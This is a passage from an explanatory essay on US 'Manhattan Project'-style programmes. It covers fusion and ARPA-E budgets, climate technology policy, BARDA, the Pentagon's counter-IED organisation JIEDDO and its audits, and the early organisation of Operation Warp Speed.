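Federal strategy has changed to match. In its October 2025 roadmap, the Department of Energy plans to provide test facilities and research while companies build the plants, with private industry expanding in the 2030s. The roadmap's unsolved problems include finding materials that can survive the neutrons from fusion, which the canceled Richland facility was meant to study. The department created an Office of Fusion in November 2025, but this is not the kind of crash program McCormack wanted, because the government is not directing the construction of a reactor.

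Fusion funding still depends on a yearly budget debate. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for $744.8 million in the U.S. Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request*, a cut of about $45 million, but Congress provided $806 million. Prices have roughly tripled since fiscal 1981, when the act passed, so $806 million buys about two-thirds of what the fusion budget bought then. In April 2026, the department's agency for high-risk energy research, ARPA-E, committed $135 million to fusion over 18 months, its largest fusion investment so far. Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump was seeking to cut other parts of the fusion budget at the same time, and that the industry considered federal support too small.

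## When the call produces a small agency: climate and biodefense

In a speech at Oak Ridge in May 2008, Senator Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a climate program with seven goals, including fusion. He called it a new Manhattan Project, but Congress never created it. The government did start something much smaller in those years, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which has about sixty staff and makes short-term grants for risky energy research. Congress had authorized ARPA-E nine months before Alexander's speech, so the speech did not lead to it, but both came out of the same campaign for more federal research.

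### What the climate calls asked for

One of the first academic calls was for research into geoengineering rather than energy. Jay Michaelson, a young lawyer, made it in a 1998 article in the Stanford Environmental Law Journal subtitled "A Climate Change Manhattan Project". Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to offset global warming, for example by putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Michaelson later explained in *Geoengineering and Climate Management* (2010) that he did not prefer this to cutting emissions, but doubted that politicians would make the cuts because the highest costs would fall on some of the most powerful companies.

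Geoengineering suits the Manhattan Project model better than clean energy does, because one government could pay for it and carry it out without finding customers. But reflecting sunlight, one form of geoengineering, would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic, and stopping suddenly could be dangerous. Congress did not create a geoengineering crash program. In October 2010 the House science committee published a report listing 26 areas for research, but it wanted existing agencies to do the work rather than a new office. Republicans won the House the next month, and according to Michaelson their leaders ignored the report.

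Most calls in the 2000s were for new sources of energy. In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin list several by academics, including a 2005 article in a US military journal and a 2006 article on biofuels. Representative Jay Inslee introduced a New Apollo Energy Act in 2007, and Representative Randy Forbes introduced a New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence in June 2008. Both of that year's presidential candidates, John McCain and Barack Obama, had also called for a Manhattan Project for energy.

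Alexander's version was to last five years. Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Manhattan Project for Clean Energy Independence* gives his seven "grand challenges":

- make plug-in electric cars and trucks commonplace
- capture and store carbon from coal plants
- make solar power as cheap as power from fossil fuels
- reprocess and store nuclear waste safely
- make advanced biofuels as cheap as gasoline
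- make new buildings green
- provide energy from fusion

The program was to put the country "firmly on a path" to clean energy independence within a generation; he did not expect to finish in five years. He used "independence" to mean that no foreign supplier could hold the United States hostage. He wanted centralized, gruff leadership like Groves's, but did not say who would lead, what powers that person would have or how much the program would cost.

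The plan was also inconsistent. Alexander quoted a Los Alamos engineer's description of trying every approach at once "without regard to cost," but insisted that his own program's solutions fit the family budget. He also agreed with a Democratic colleague, Jeff Bingaman, that several "mini-Manhattan Projects" would be better than one, which left little for a single director like Groves to run. His history was questionable too. He began with a story in which Roosevelt asks a Tennessee senator in 1942 to hide $2 billion in an appropriations bill, but at the end of that year Bush was still estimating the cost at $400 million and wanted to avoid going through the appropriations committees.

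Alexander (2019) renewed the call in a Senate speech, *New Manhattan Project for Clean Energy*, as a Republican answer to the Green New Deal, a much broader Democratic plan for climate and the economy. He now listed ten challenges, including advanced nuclear reactors, better batteries and faster computers. This time he also gave a cost, saying it would take another $6 billion a year to double the budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science and its laboratories. He had not yet written a bill, according to Roll Call's *Republican proposes Green ‘Manhattan Project’ in lieu of Green New Deal*.

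Alexander was better placed to get the money than most people who call for a Manhattan Project, because he chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote the department's budget. But Senate leaders set how much his subcommittee could spend, and he needed other members to agree. *Senate Energy Innovation Push Gains Steam* (Thomas, 2019) found that he had often secured strong budgets for the department but never achieved his more ambitious goals. He left the Senate in January 2021.

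### ARPA-E's budget and methods

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed ARPA-E. In May 2005 Alexander and a few other members of Congress asked them for the ten most important steps to protect the country's lead in science and technology. The Academies replied that October with twenty recommendations. One was to create an energy version of DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that built a forerunner of the internet. The new agency's budget would start at $300 million a year and grow to $1 billion within about six years.

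The America COMPETES Act of August 2007 authorized the first $300 million for ARPA-E. President George W. Bush signed it, though his administration thought companies should do this kind of work. Congress provided no money until 2009, when ARPA-E received $400 million from Obama's economic stimulus law and $15 million from the regular budget. The table shows its budget in selected years, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The figures from 2025 on are from the Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, its budget request for fiscal 2027, and the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

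| Fiscal year | ARPA-E budget |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 415 |
| 2011 | 180 |
| 2017 | 306 |
| 2021 | 427 |
| 2023 | 470 |
| 2025 | 460 |
| 2026 | 350 |
| 2027 | 200 requested, 300 in the House bill |

ARPA-E has never received even half of the $1 billion a year that the Academies had in mind. The Energy Act of 2020 authorized $761 million for fiscal 2025, but Congress appropriated 60% of that. The agency has been harder to abolish than the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, though. President Trump repeatedly proposed closing it in his first term, and Congress raised its budget instead.

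ARPA-E's program directors are technical experts with considerable freedom to choose what to fund. A director identifies a promising area, checks what companies and other agencies are already doing there, and proposes a program that lasts about three years. Research teams then compete for grants and must meet strict technical and commercial milestones, so the agency can move money away from failing projects. Every three years the agency also invites ideas from any area of energy, so technologies that no director has thought of also have a chance.

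ARPA-E is almost the reverse of a crash program. Groves paid for several ways of reaching one goal because he could not risk failure, whereas ARPA-E's directors have many goals and can let most projects fail. They also have no national deadline and cannot make anyone build or buy what the researchers invent.

Evaluations of ARPA-E have been mostly favorable, but the evidence of commercial success is weaker. In 2017 a National Academies committee found that the agency was making progress and did not need reform. About a quarter of its projects had attracted further funding, but the committee thought it was too early to expect ARPA-E to have transformed the energy market. In 2020 Anna Goldstein and colleagues published a study in Nature Energy of 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. These companies were clearly more inventive than similar ones, judging by their patents. They also did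 better in business than applicants the agency had rejected, but no better than other clean-technology start-ups.

The study was small and covered only the agency's first grants, and the companies that won them may have been better to begin with. Still, the results suggest that the agency is better at producing inventions than at getting them to market. ARPA-E's managers seem to have reached a similar conclusion. In 2019 they began offering larger follow-on grants to successful projects, because investors wanted to see the technologies work at a realistic scale.

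ARPA-E is in a weaker position in 2026 than it was two years earlier. Congress cut its budget by 24% for fiscal 2026, and the administration asked for a further 43% cut for 2027, which would leave enough for one open competition and at most two new focused programs. Hiar (2026), in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, reported that in August the National Academies strongly endorsed the department's innovation arm, which the administration has tried to eliminate or shrink. ARPA-E is still starting new work. Patel (2026), in *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*, reported in December that the agency was testing a quicker way to fund exploratory research outside its established programs.

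### One customer or millions

David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin, who study innovation policy, wanted much more public spending on climate technology but thought the Manhattan Project and Apollo were "wrongheaded" models for it. In both programs, the government was effectively the only customer. Climate technologies range from wind turbines to better ways of running a dairy farm, and companies and households worldwide have to pay for them and keep them working for decades. The economist Barrett (2009) likewise wrote that a single technology deployed by a single government could not solve the problem.

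Grossman had criticized energy programs for ignoring the market. Mowery and colleagues looked more closely at what happens after the first sale. A utility considering a new kind of power plant has to compare it with an old kind whose costs and faults engineers know well. The first versions of almost any complex technology are expensive and unreliable, and they improve largely because people use them and manufacturers learn from the problems. Without early buyers, a good invention may never become a good product. Mowery and colleagues wanted a price on carbon emissions, so that the price of fossil fuels would include their cost to society, and thought that early buyers might need subsidies as well.

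They also objected to central control and restricted information. Climate technologies improve faster if many companies can learn from one another, but a secret program does not share its results. They wanted governments to limit patents on publicly funded research and license the rest widely. They still saw a need for a central body to set broad priorities and judge results, and for funding that companies could rely on for years.

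They preferred three other American models. Farm research programs spread money among the states, and local advisers showed farmers how to use the results. In medicine, NIH built basic knowledge and trained scientists. In electronics, the armed forces bought early computer chips at high prices and often required the supplier to share its methods with a second company. None was perfect. Farm research, for example, served established producers so closely that it was slow to take up biotechnology.

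The electronics case complicates their argument about customers, because the armed forces dominated the early market. A government that buys for its own needs can start a civilian industry if the product then becomes cheap enough for everyone else. Hart (2019), in *Declare Cold War on Global Warming*, rejected both Alexander's comparison and the Green New Deal and proposed the Cold War as a better model.

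*A “Manhattan Project” for climate change?* (Yang and Oppenheimer, 2007) distinguishes "technology push," in which governments pay for research, from "demand pull," in which policy gives people a reason to buy the result. Companies underinvest in research because competitors can copy it, and research subsidies address that problem. They don't address the larger one, which is that polluters do not pay for the damage they do, so even a successful clean technology may find no buyers.

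The two authors, both then at Princeton, cited synthetic fuels as a warning. They quoted a senator who had predicted in 1980 that historians would rank the Synthetic Fuels Corporation with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. They preferred emissions limits with tradable permits, as under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The government would set the limit, and companies would find the cheapest way to meet it. They supported more research and did not object to ARPA-E, then still a proposal, as long as nobody treated it as a substitute for regulation.

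### What made solar panels and batteries cheap

In 2008 Alexander said that solar power supplied 0.01% of American electricity and that panels for a house cost $25,000 to $30,000. In 2019 he put its share at about 2% and said that the cost of power from large solar plants had nearly halved in five years. He offered this as evidence that a five-year program could achieve a great deal, but the progress had come without the program he was proposing.

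In a 2018 study in Energy Policy, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik tried to separate the causes of the roughly 97% fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2012. They calculated how much of the fall came from changes in factors such as panel efficiency, the price of silicon and factory size. They then asked whether each change came from research, larger-scale production or experience in the factory. Government and company research combined made the largest contribution over the whole period, but larger-scale production became almost as important after 2001.

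Much of the research took place in companies that expected to sell more panels, so the result favors the advocates of research less than it seems to. The study attributed about 60% of the fall in cost to policies that expanded the market, because growing sales paid for larger factories and gave companies a reason to improve their products. An especially important policy was Germany's, which from 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers later built huge factories to supply that market and others.

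Research mattered more for lithium-ion batteries. Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Trancik estimated in 2021 that public and private research, mostly in chemistry and materials, accounted for more than half of the fall in cost between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, with larger-scale production the second-biggest contributor. Many early customers wanted lighter phones and laptops, so the industry grew for years before electric cars became an important market. Subsidies and rules for electric cars then helped the industry grow much larger.

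These estimates depend on judgments about which savings to credit to research, and they end before some of the largest expansions in production. But they support the critics' main point that cheap clean technology needed buyers as well as inventors. They give less support to Yang and Oppenheimer's preference for emission limits over product subsidies, whose effectiveness the two had called highly uncertain. For solar panels, expensive subsidies probably did more than emission limits to create the market. This is closer to the view of Mowery and colleagues, who had mentioned the German subsidies as an example of support for early buyers.

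Germany's guaranteed price was similar to the price guarantees that failed to create a synthetic fuels industry. The results probably differed partly because solar panels are small and made by the million, so manufacturers could improve them many times in the years it took to build one synfuels plant. Making each panel also lowered the cost of the next one a little, and eventually many buyers no longer needed the guarantee.

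### The research budget that did not double

Advocates of a climate Manhattan Project can reply, as supporters of fusion do, that nobody has tried it. Alexander's figures imply a budget of about $12 billion a year for the Office of Science. The office received $8.25 billion for fiscal 2026, about two-thirds of that amount, and less after adjusting for seven years of inflation. The administration requested $7.14 billion for fiscal 2027, but the House bill would provide $8.53 billion.

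The reply is partly right. Research did much to make solar panels and batteries cheaper, and some other technologies on Alexander's lists, such as fusion and carbon capture, are still too expensive to sell widely. More research might help them more than another subsidy for solar panels would. But a research budget doesn't create customers. Solar power and electric cars, which made some of the fastest progress, had large subsidies for buyers. Carbon capture had far fewer customers, since a power company that can release carbon dioxide for free has little reason to pay to capture it.

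Environmental groups made this objection when Alexander renewed his call. NRDC's *GOP “Innovation Agenda” Won’t Stop Climate Change* argued that the time for research alone had passed and that Congress needed to set firm limits on emissions. Alexander answered in his speech that most of the growth in emissions was in developing countries, which would need cheap technology whatever the United States did at home. He was right that American limits would not bind China or India, but large markets were a big part of why solar panels had become cheap.

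The government did later spend heavily on the stage between research and the market. The 2021 infrastructure law provided more than $20 billion for demonstration projects, many times ARPA-E's annual budget. In November 2025 the Department of Energy merged the office that ran them with its renewable energy and efficiency programs to form a new office. The administration then asked Congress to cut the new office's budget from $3.03 billion to $1.12 billion, according to the House Science Committee. Companies planning a plant that will run for thirty years have good reason to be wary of such changes, which is why Mowery and colleagues considered stable funding so important.

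### Frist's call and BARDA

Biodefense had a customer from the start in the federal government, which is often the only large buyer because few people would buy a smallpox or anthrax drug in an ordinary year. In 2004, three years after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists, Congress created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines for a national stockpile.

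In June 2005 Bill Frist, a heart surgeon and the Senate majority leader, called for "a Manhattan Project for the 21st century" against infectious disease and biological weapons in a speech at Harvard. He wanted more basic research, closer cooperation with industry, and stockpiles of treatments and vaccines with a network to distribute them. In December 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop medical products for emergencies.

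BioShield's problems gave Congress a more direct reason to create BARDA than Frist's speech did, and the law's sponsor was Senator Richard Burr of North Carolina. The speech came before the law, but that doesn't show it led to the law. Under BioShield, the government promised to buy finished products but generally paid only on delivery, so small companies could run out of money during the years of testing and factory work beforehand. Large drug companies had more profitable work. The largest early contract, worth $877.5 million, was with a small company called VaxGen for a new anthrax vaccine. On 19 December 2006, the same day Bush signed the law creating BARDA, the government canceled that contract after VaxGen missed a deadline to start a clinical trial.

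BARDA could pay companies as they reached milestones, before they had anything to deliver. This filled the gap between early research, which NIH already funded, and the purchases that BioShield had promised. ARPA-E's inventors also had money for early research, but they had no guaranteed buyer.

The new office, BARDA, was much smaller than Frist's slogan suggested and less independent than Burr had first proposed. It sat inside the Department of Health and Human Services. Burr's original bill would have exempted it from the law that lets the public request government records, but critics objected, and the final version protected only certain sensitive technical information. Congress authorized about $1.07 billion for the first three years but initially provided only about $100 million a year for developing new products. BARDA's budget later grew, and the Food and Drug Administration approved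 or cleared dozens of products that BARDA had supported. In 2020 it became one of the main offices through which the government paid for COVID-19 vaccines.

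## How spending is checked: the campaign against roadside bombs

In 2006, the year Congress created BARDA, the Pentagon answered another call for a Manhattan Project by setting up a much larger organization, the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO). It was meant to protect American troops from improvised explosive devices (IEDs), the homemade bombs that insurgents hid along roads in Iraq and Afghanistan. It received almost $3.6 billion in its first year. JIEDDO had an urgent threat to address, a government customer and plenty of money, but it did not control other agencies' work on IEDs and could not reliably tell whether its own work was succeeding.

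### From 12 people to 1,900

Bomb incidents aimed at American and allied forces in Iraq rose from 22 in June 2003 to more than 600 per month one year later, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Warfighter Support* (2009). In October 2003, the Army formed a 12-person task force with $20 million. It worked mainly on training and tactics and had no authority over the other armed services.

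In June 2004 General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, wrote to Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz asking for a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to find a technical solution. A month later Wolfowitz turned the Army group into a task force for all the services, with $100 million. The task force had a budget of more than $1.3 billion in 2005 and became JIEDDO in February 2006. By that June, insurgents in Iraq were using more than 2,000 bombs a month.

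Abizaid's command wanted the country's best scientists to work on the problem with almost unlimited resources, according to *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008), a report by the House Armed Services Committee's oversight subcommittee. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, found in 2011 that Congress had authorized $20.8 billion for the organization (JIEDDO) over six years. Appropriations kept pace with authorizations, unlike those for fusion, and exceeded $17 billion by fiscal 2010. By September 2010 JIEDDO had about 1,900 staff, of whom 1,666 were contractors.

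The Pentagon built all this without systematically checking whether an existing organization could do the job. An Army official told GAO that his colleagues were under pressure to find an immediate solution and thought a new group would be quickest. In his 1958 rules for crash programs, Groves had recommended using existing organizations wherever possible.

### Flexible money and a $25 million limit

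JIEDDO divided its work into three parts. "Defeat the Device," which took 56% of its money in fiscal 2007 and 2008, paid for jammers, detectors, robots and armor. "Attack the Network," with 30%, supported efforts to find the people who financed, built and planted the bombs. "Train the Force," with 12%, taught soldiers to recognize bombs, partly on practice roads lined with fake bombs. JIEDDO's early emphasis on devices had left the bombers almost untouched, so it gradually put more effort into finding them.

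The Pentagon normally has to keep funds for research, equipment and operations separate, but it could move JIEDDO's "colorless" money among these uses without first asking the congressional defense committees. JIEDDO also had three years to use each appropriation. Most of the money came through emergency wartime bills, which the House and Senate Armed Services Committees did not review in the usual way. Congress still required regular reports on JIEDDO's spending, so it could see far more than it had of the Manhattan Project.

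The main internal check was a price limit. JIEDDO's director could approve a project, or "initiative," costing up to $25 million. Anything more expensive had to go to a panel of senior Pentagon managers and then to the deputy secretary of defense. JIEDDO aimed to develop a countermeasure in 4 to 12 months and to test it in the field within two years. One of the armed services was then supposed to take over the cost.

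JIEDDO usually sent the money for a project to one of the military services, whose program manager hired the contractors and supervised the work. This let the new organization start quickly, but it meant that the people who chose a project and the people who managed it worked for different bosses.

### A coordinator without command

Under the Pentagon's directive, JIEDDO was to "focus (lead, advocate, coordinate)" all the department's work against IEDs. This wording did not give its director the power to stop another agency's project or take over its budget. The military services kept the right to develop and buy their own equipment. According to the Center for Public Integrity, GAO found that more than a hundred agencies inside and outside the Pentagon had continued their own programs and many had expanded them.

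The campaign's largest purchase, the heavily armored trucks known as MRAPs, was mostly outside JIEDDO's control. JIEDDO bought the first 250 for bomb-disposal teams, but a separate task force bought more than 22,000 others. Estimates of the trucks' cost range from GAO's $22.7 billion in 2010 to the Center's $36 billion. Even the lower figure exceeds what Congress authorized for JIEDDO over six years.

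Representative Duncan D. Hunter, a former Marine who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, wanted JIEDDO's director, Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, to act like a commander. At an October 2009 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Defeating the Improvised Explosive Device (IED) and Other Asymmetric Threats* (2010), Hunter argued that aircraft should watch the most dangerous roads in Afghanistan around the clock, as an Army unit had done in Iraq, and catch people digging in bombs. He told Metz that "the buck has to stop with you." Metz answered that JIEDDO was "an enabling organization" and that commanders in the field had to decide how to use what it gave them.

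Metz had a good reason for this, since a general in Washington could not sensibly decide which road in Helmand a drone should watch on a given morning. Groves did not have this problem because his factories and laboratories were not in a war zone. But Metz's reason does not explain why JIEDDO also had so little control over research and purchasing at home.

In 2012, GAO identified 1,340 initiatives against IEDs that the Pentagon had funded since 2008, and JIEDDO had run only 596 of them. The Center for Public Integrity reported that 19 organizations had 107 initiatives to neutralize bombs set off by cell phones. Pentagon officials replied that apparent overlap could be misleading. They said, for example, that the 60 chemical sensor projects GAO had counted were meant to detect different substances. GAO answered that nobody could tell how different the projects were without a complete list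 of them.

Some duplication makes sense in a crash program. Metz argued that overlapping projects could cover gaps, and the Manhattan Project also pursued several methods at once. But Groves knew about all of them and could move money among them. Metz conceded at the hearing that JIEDDO had no comprehensive database, so much of its overlap cannot have been deliberate.

Poor coordination also produced equipment that the services had not asked for. JIEDDO paid for a jammer that soldiers could carry because Abizaid's old command wanted one, although neither the Army nor the Marine Corps had a formal requirement for it. Soldiers in Iraq found it too heavy. The services were understandably reluctant to pay for such equipment later, which left JIEDDO supporting old projects with money meant for new ones.

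### What the auditors found

GAO's *Defense Management* (2008) examined 24 initiatives from the first half of fiscal 2007, most of them among JIEDDO's most expensive. JIEDDO had committed $795 million to 18 of the 24 without proper authorization. It had also put at least 83% of the $1.34 billion under review in the wrong spending category, which made it hard to tell what JIEDDO was paying for.

Two years later the problems were still there. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) examined 56 of JIEDDO's costliest initiatives, worth $4.67 billion. JIEDDO had labeled 26 of them, costing about $1.5 billion, "overhead," a category exempt from its review process. The other 30 went through the process. For 22 of those, officials had skipped required steps or lacked documents to show that they had followed the steps, so only 8 of the 56 were reviewed without either problem.

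JIEDDO sometimes drew very fine distinctions between projects and overhead. When it paid for actors to play Iraqis at an Army training center, it reviewed the contract for actors with speaking parts as a counter-IED project but treated the silent extras as overhead. It also classed a $67.4 million airborne radar for spotting people on the ground as overhead, reasoning that the radar was still in development. The deputy secretary therefore never had to approve the radar, although it cost more than twice the $25 million limit.

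In other cases JIEDDO did not wait for approval. In March 2008 it committed $28.7 million to an initiative that it expected to cost $348 million, about a month before the deputy secretary approved the project. The Center for Public Integrity reported that JIEDDO had started another project by recording only the first quarter's $8 million of an expected $57 million cost.

These audits show that the main check on JIEDDO's expensive projects, the ones the rules were supposed to catch, often failed. They do not show that JIEDDO wasted $795 million or $1.5 billion. A project can skip a review and still save lives, and the deputy secretary might have approved most of these projects anyway. The auditors also chose expensive initiatives on purpose, so the failure rates may not apply to the several hundred others.

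JIEDDO had internal watchdogs, but its managers gave them little support. It planned an internal review office with several staff but hired only one person, who left in February 2009. A separate oversight division reported that JIEDDO's testing unit was not checking its own work properly. Managers called the division's reviews redundant and took away its responsibility for testing. A later internal audit showed that the division was right, but by then managers were planning to abolish it.

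Congress's strongest power over JIEDDO was to withhold its money, but this was hard to use because no member wanted voters to think he or she had shortchanged the fight against roadside bombs. In May 2008 the House passed a bill to withhold at least half of JIEDDO's uncommitted funds until officials explained their plans in more detail, according to Government Executive's *House-passed bill would ramp up IED office oversight* (2008). The House committee made a similar threat over the 2010 budget, but the Senate would not agree.

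Smaller, more specific challenges to JIEDDO's spending worked better. In 2010 Senate appropriators asked for a full account of its personnel costs. JIEDDO had listed $215 million for staff and infrastructure, and a search of its other accounts found another $420 million, mostly for contractors. Congress also refused a request for $400 million after the Pentagon used the same amount of JIEDDO's money for two Army programs that were short of funds. Members could defend that cut because it did not take equipment away from soldiers.

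### Why the numbers could not settle the argument

Money had to go through the right channels, but it mattered more whether that money protected anyone. JIEDDO measured its own activity by how quickly it answered requests from the field and how many initiatives it had assessed. It had no reliable way to separate its effect on outcomes from the effects of everything else happening in the two wars.

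For a time its officials cited the number of bombs insurgents needed to cause one American casualty. That number was rising in Iraq, and they argued that the enemy had to work harder to do the same damage. The House subcommittee objected that the number could rise even as more soldiers died. The invented figures below show how this could happen. They also show the problem with another common measure, the share of bombs that troops found before they exploded.

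| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs planted | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Bombs found before exploding | 500 | 1,500 |
| Casualties | 100 | 200 |
| Bombs per casualty | 10 | 15 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% |

In this example, bombs per casualty rises by half, which looks like progress even though twice as many people are hurt. Troops find three times as many bombs, but the detection rate does not change, so the program appears to be failing. Both figures are accurate, but neither measures how many casualties there would have been without the program.

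The real detection rate stayed near 50% for years, which is strong evidence that JIEDDO did not find what Abizaid had asked for, a dependable technical way to detect bombs from a safe distance. Lieutenant General Michael Oates, who succeeded Metz, said in 2011 that the best detectors were still dogs with their handlers, local informants and the trained eyes of soldiers.

The rate is much weaker evidence that JIEDDO achieved nothing. Bombers kept changing their methods, so finding half of the bombs in 2010 may have taken more skill than finding half in 2006. The rate also leaves out bombs that insurgents never planted because troops had caught the bomb maker. It may not count the jammers' successes either, since soldiers who drove past a jammed bomb might never know it was there.

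Casualty figures were just as hard to interpret. Bomb attacks in Iraq fell from almost 2,000 a month in 2007 to about 500 in 2010. But by then American strategy had changed, former insurgents had turned against al-Qaeda, a major militia had declared a ceasefire and most of the coalition's troops had left. In Afghanistan, bombs killed 268 American soldiers in 2010, compared with 349 in the previous nine years combined, though many more Americans were fighting there that year. It would be unfair to blame JIEDDO for all of those deaths or to credit it with all of the improvement in Iraq.

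JIEDDO could have learned more from individual projects. At a general's request, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, compared bomb incidents before and after one initiative began. Incidents had increased where JIEDDO expected them to fall. The initiative may not have caused the increase, since commanders may have used it in places that were already getting worse. But JIEDDO officials told GAO that they had not analyzed the data because the data "would not demonstrate effectiveness." Such evidence could have helped them decide to fix a project or stop paying for it.

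### An enemy who adapted

The best case for JIEDDO is its radio jammers. Insurgents often set off bombs with cell phones, garage-door openers and other wireless devices, and a jammer could block the signal. By 2008 JIEDDO had developed and bought 47,000 of them, at a cost of more than $3 billion. Some early models also blocked the troops' own radios, so soldiers had to choose which to turn off. Still, the Center for Public Integrity, which criticized much of JIEDDO's work, wrote that nobody doubted the jammers had saved lives.

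Insurgents responded by changing frequencies or using other triggers. Metz said his predecessor had told him that JIEDDO would soon be out of the jamming business, but "the enemy votes." Insurgents also adapted to the Rhino, a hot metal box mounted on a pole in front of a vehicle to set off heat-triggered bombs early. JIEDDO spent $59 million to improve it and buy 16,000. It worked well until insurgents re-aimed their bombs to hit the vehicle behind the box.

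JIEDDO could not solve its problem once and move on to production, because each success gave the other side a reason to try something else. Trying something else was also inexpensive, since a garage-door opener cost much less than a new generation of jammers. The Manhattan Project did not have this difficulty because the physics of uranium stayed the same after physicists learned how to split it.

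Oates thought this justified accepting failures. He compared himself to a venture capitalist and said of projects that did not work, "Some call that waste — I call it risk." One of these projects was a vehicle that fired artificial lightning to set off buried bombs. Wolfowitz approved $30 million for it in 2005, despite scientists' doubts about damp ground and dust. In tests in Afghanistan the next year, it struggled on steep slopes, had to be almost on top of a bomb to work, and reportedly kept firing after its operators switched it off. JIEDDO dropped it but later put another $1.5 million into a Marine Corps version.

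The House subcommittee largely agreed with Oates about risk. It recommended that the Pentagon tolerate some failed initiatives and accept more risk while troops were taking heavy casualties. A month's delay for paperwork could mean more deaths, so JIEDDO's staff had reason to put equipment first.

But a venture capitalist needs to know which investments have failed. William Solis, who led GAO's reviews, said officials should be able to identify a bad product and stop buying it. The need for speed explains why JIEDDO might approve a jammer before the review was complete, but not why staff could not find the files afterward or ignored unwelcome results. The Pentagon could have let urgent projects start at once and required a proper review within a few months.

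### Better controls, fewer bombs to fight

JIEDDO and the Pentagon eventually carried out all nine recommendations from the 2010 audit, according to the follow-up record for GAO's *Warfighter Support*. In December 2010 JIEDDO issued clearer rules on which projects had to go through review. By July 2013 it had 38 positions for specialists in buying military equipment, up from none in early 2010. New software recorded 13 decision points for each initiative, and anyone who overrode a documentation step had to give a reason and the approver's name.

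JIEDDO also set up a division to oversee evaluations and began working with units in the field to plan how they would collect data. In August 2014, after testing these changes, it declared that it had fixed its weakness in judging whether initiatives worked. According to its own data, it was also delivering equipment faster than in 2007–2009, so better records had not prevented it from working quickly. But the repairs came late, as American troops had left Iraq in 2011 and the US combat mission in Afghanistan ended four months after JIEDDO fixed the last weakness.

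Officials never agreed on how long JIEDDO should last. The deputy secretary had decided by 2007 to make it a lasting institution, and Metz wanted it in the Pentagon's regular budget. But Oates said in 2011 that it was not permanent and did not seek to be. This uncertainty had made it harder to hire government staff, so JIEDDO relied more on contractors and had fewer officials to supervise them.

In 2015 the Pentagon renamed it the Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency, whose mission also covered other improvised weapons. A year later it became part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction and traces its history to the Manhattan Project.

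## A crash program that met its goal: COVID-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed is the best evidence that a modern crash program can work. The US government announced it on 15 May 2020. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the goal was 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Health workers gave the first shots on 14 December. A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more, and the previous record, for mumps, was more than four years.

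The people in charge also had a reliable way to tell whether their products worked, which the campaign against roadside bombs lacked. In a clinical trial, researchers give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then count how many in each group fall ill.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

The program's founders had the Manhattan Project in mind. Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser, had called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines in a February 2020 memo, according to 1619 Education. In April, two health officials, Peter Marks of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Robert Kadlec, wrote the proposal that became Operation Warp Speed. In a 2024 interview for *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, an economic analysis by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, Kadlec confirmed that he and Marks had modeled the program on the bomb project.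 Some accounts say its working name was "MP2," for a second Manhattan Project, but Kadlec's confirmation is better evidence. Marks, a *Star Trek* fan, came up with the name that stuck. The Daily Signal's *'Operation Warp Speed' Seeks COVID-19 Vaccine by January* reported that Trump, at the launch, called the program "unlike any our country has seen since the Manhattan Project."

The founders also had to speed up vaccine development. In late March 2020 the health department gave Johnson & Johnson about $450 million to help develop a vaccine. Paul Mango, then the department's deputy chief of staff, told Federal News Network that when the health secretary, Alex Azar, asked what the government was getting for the money, he was told that trials would begin in September. Azar, who had worked in the drug industry, thought this was business as usual.

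### A scientist and a general

Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the scientific work. General Gustave Perna, who had managed the Army's supply chains, ran operations. They reported to a board that included the health and defense secretaries and White House officials, according to American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*. Military staff far outnumbered civilian scientists among the program's roughly 90 leaders, KFF Health News reported in *Military Deeply Embedded In 'Operation Warp Speed' Leadership* (2020).

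D'Souza and colleagues found that Slaoui and Perna could make most decisions without asking permission. Mango went to the White House twice a day to report on progress, which he said kept distractions away from the team. Slaoui and Perna still lacked Groves's unified command. They controlled a great deal of money, but the companies owned the vaccines, the FDA decided whether to authorize them, and the states decided who would get them first.

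The FDA's separate role was probably an advantage, since few people would have trusted a vaccine that Slaoui had approved himself. FDA staff still worked unusually fast. They let companies overlap stages of testing and once took two weeks to turn a letter into formal guidance, which normally takes a year.

Emergency pandemic laws funded the program, so it did not have to wait for yearly appropriations. The health department, largely through BARDA, paid for early development. Defense Department contracting staff then negotiated most of the large production deals on its behalf. Many of these deals were "other transactions," agreements that are exempt from some federal contracting rules. Officials could sign one in three weeks instead of six months.

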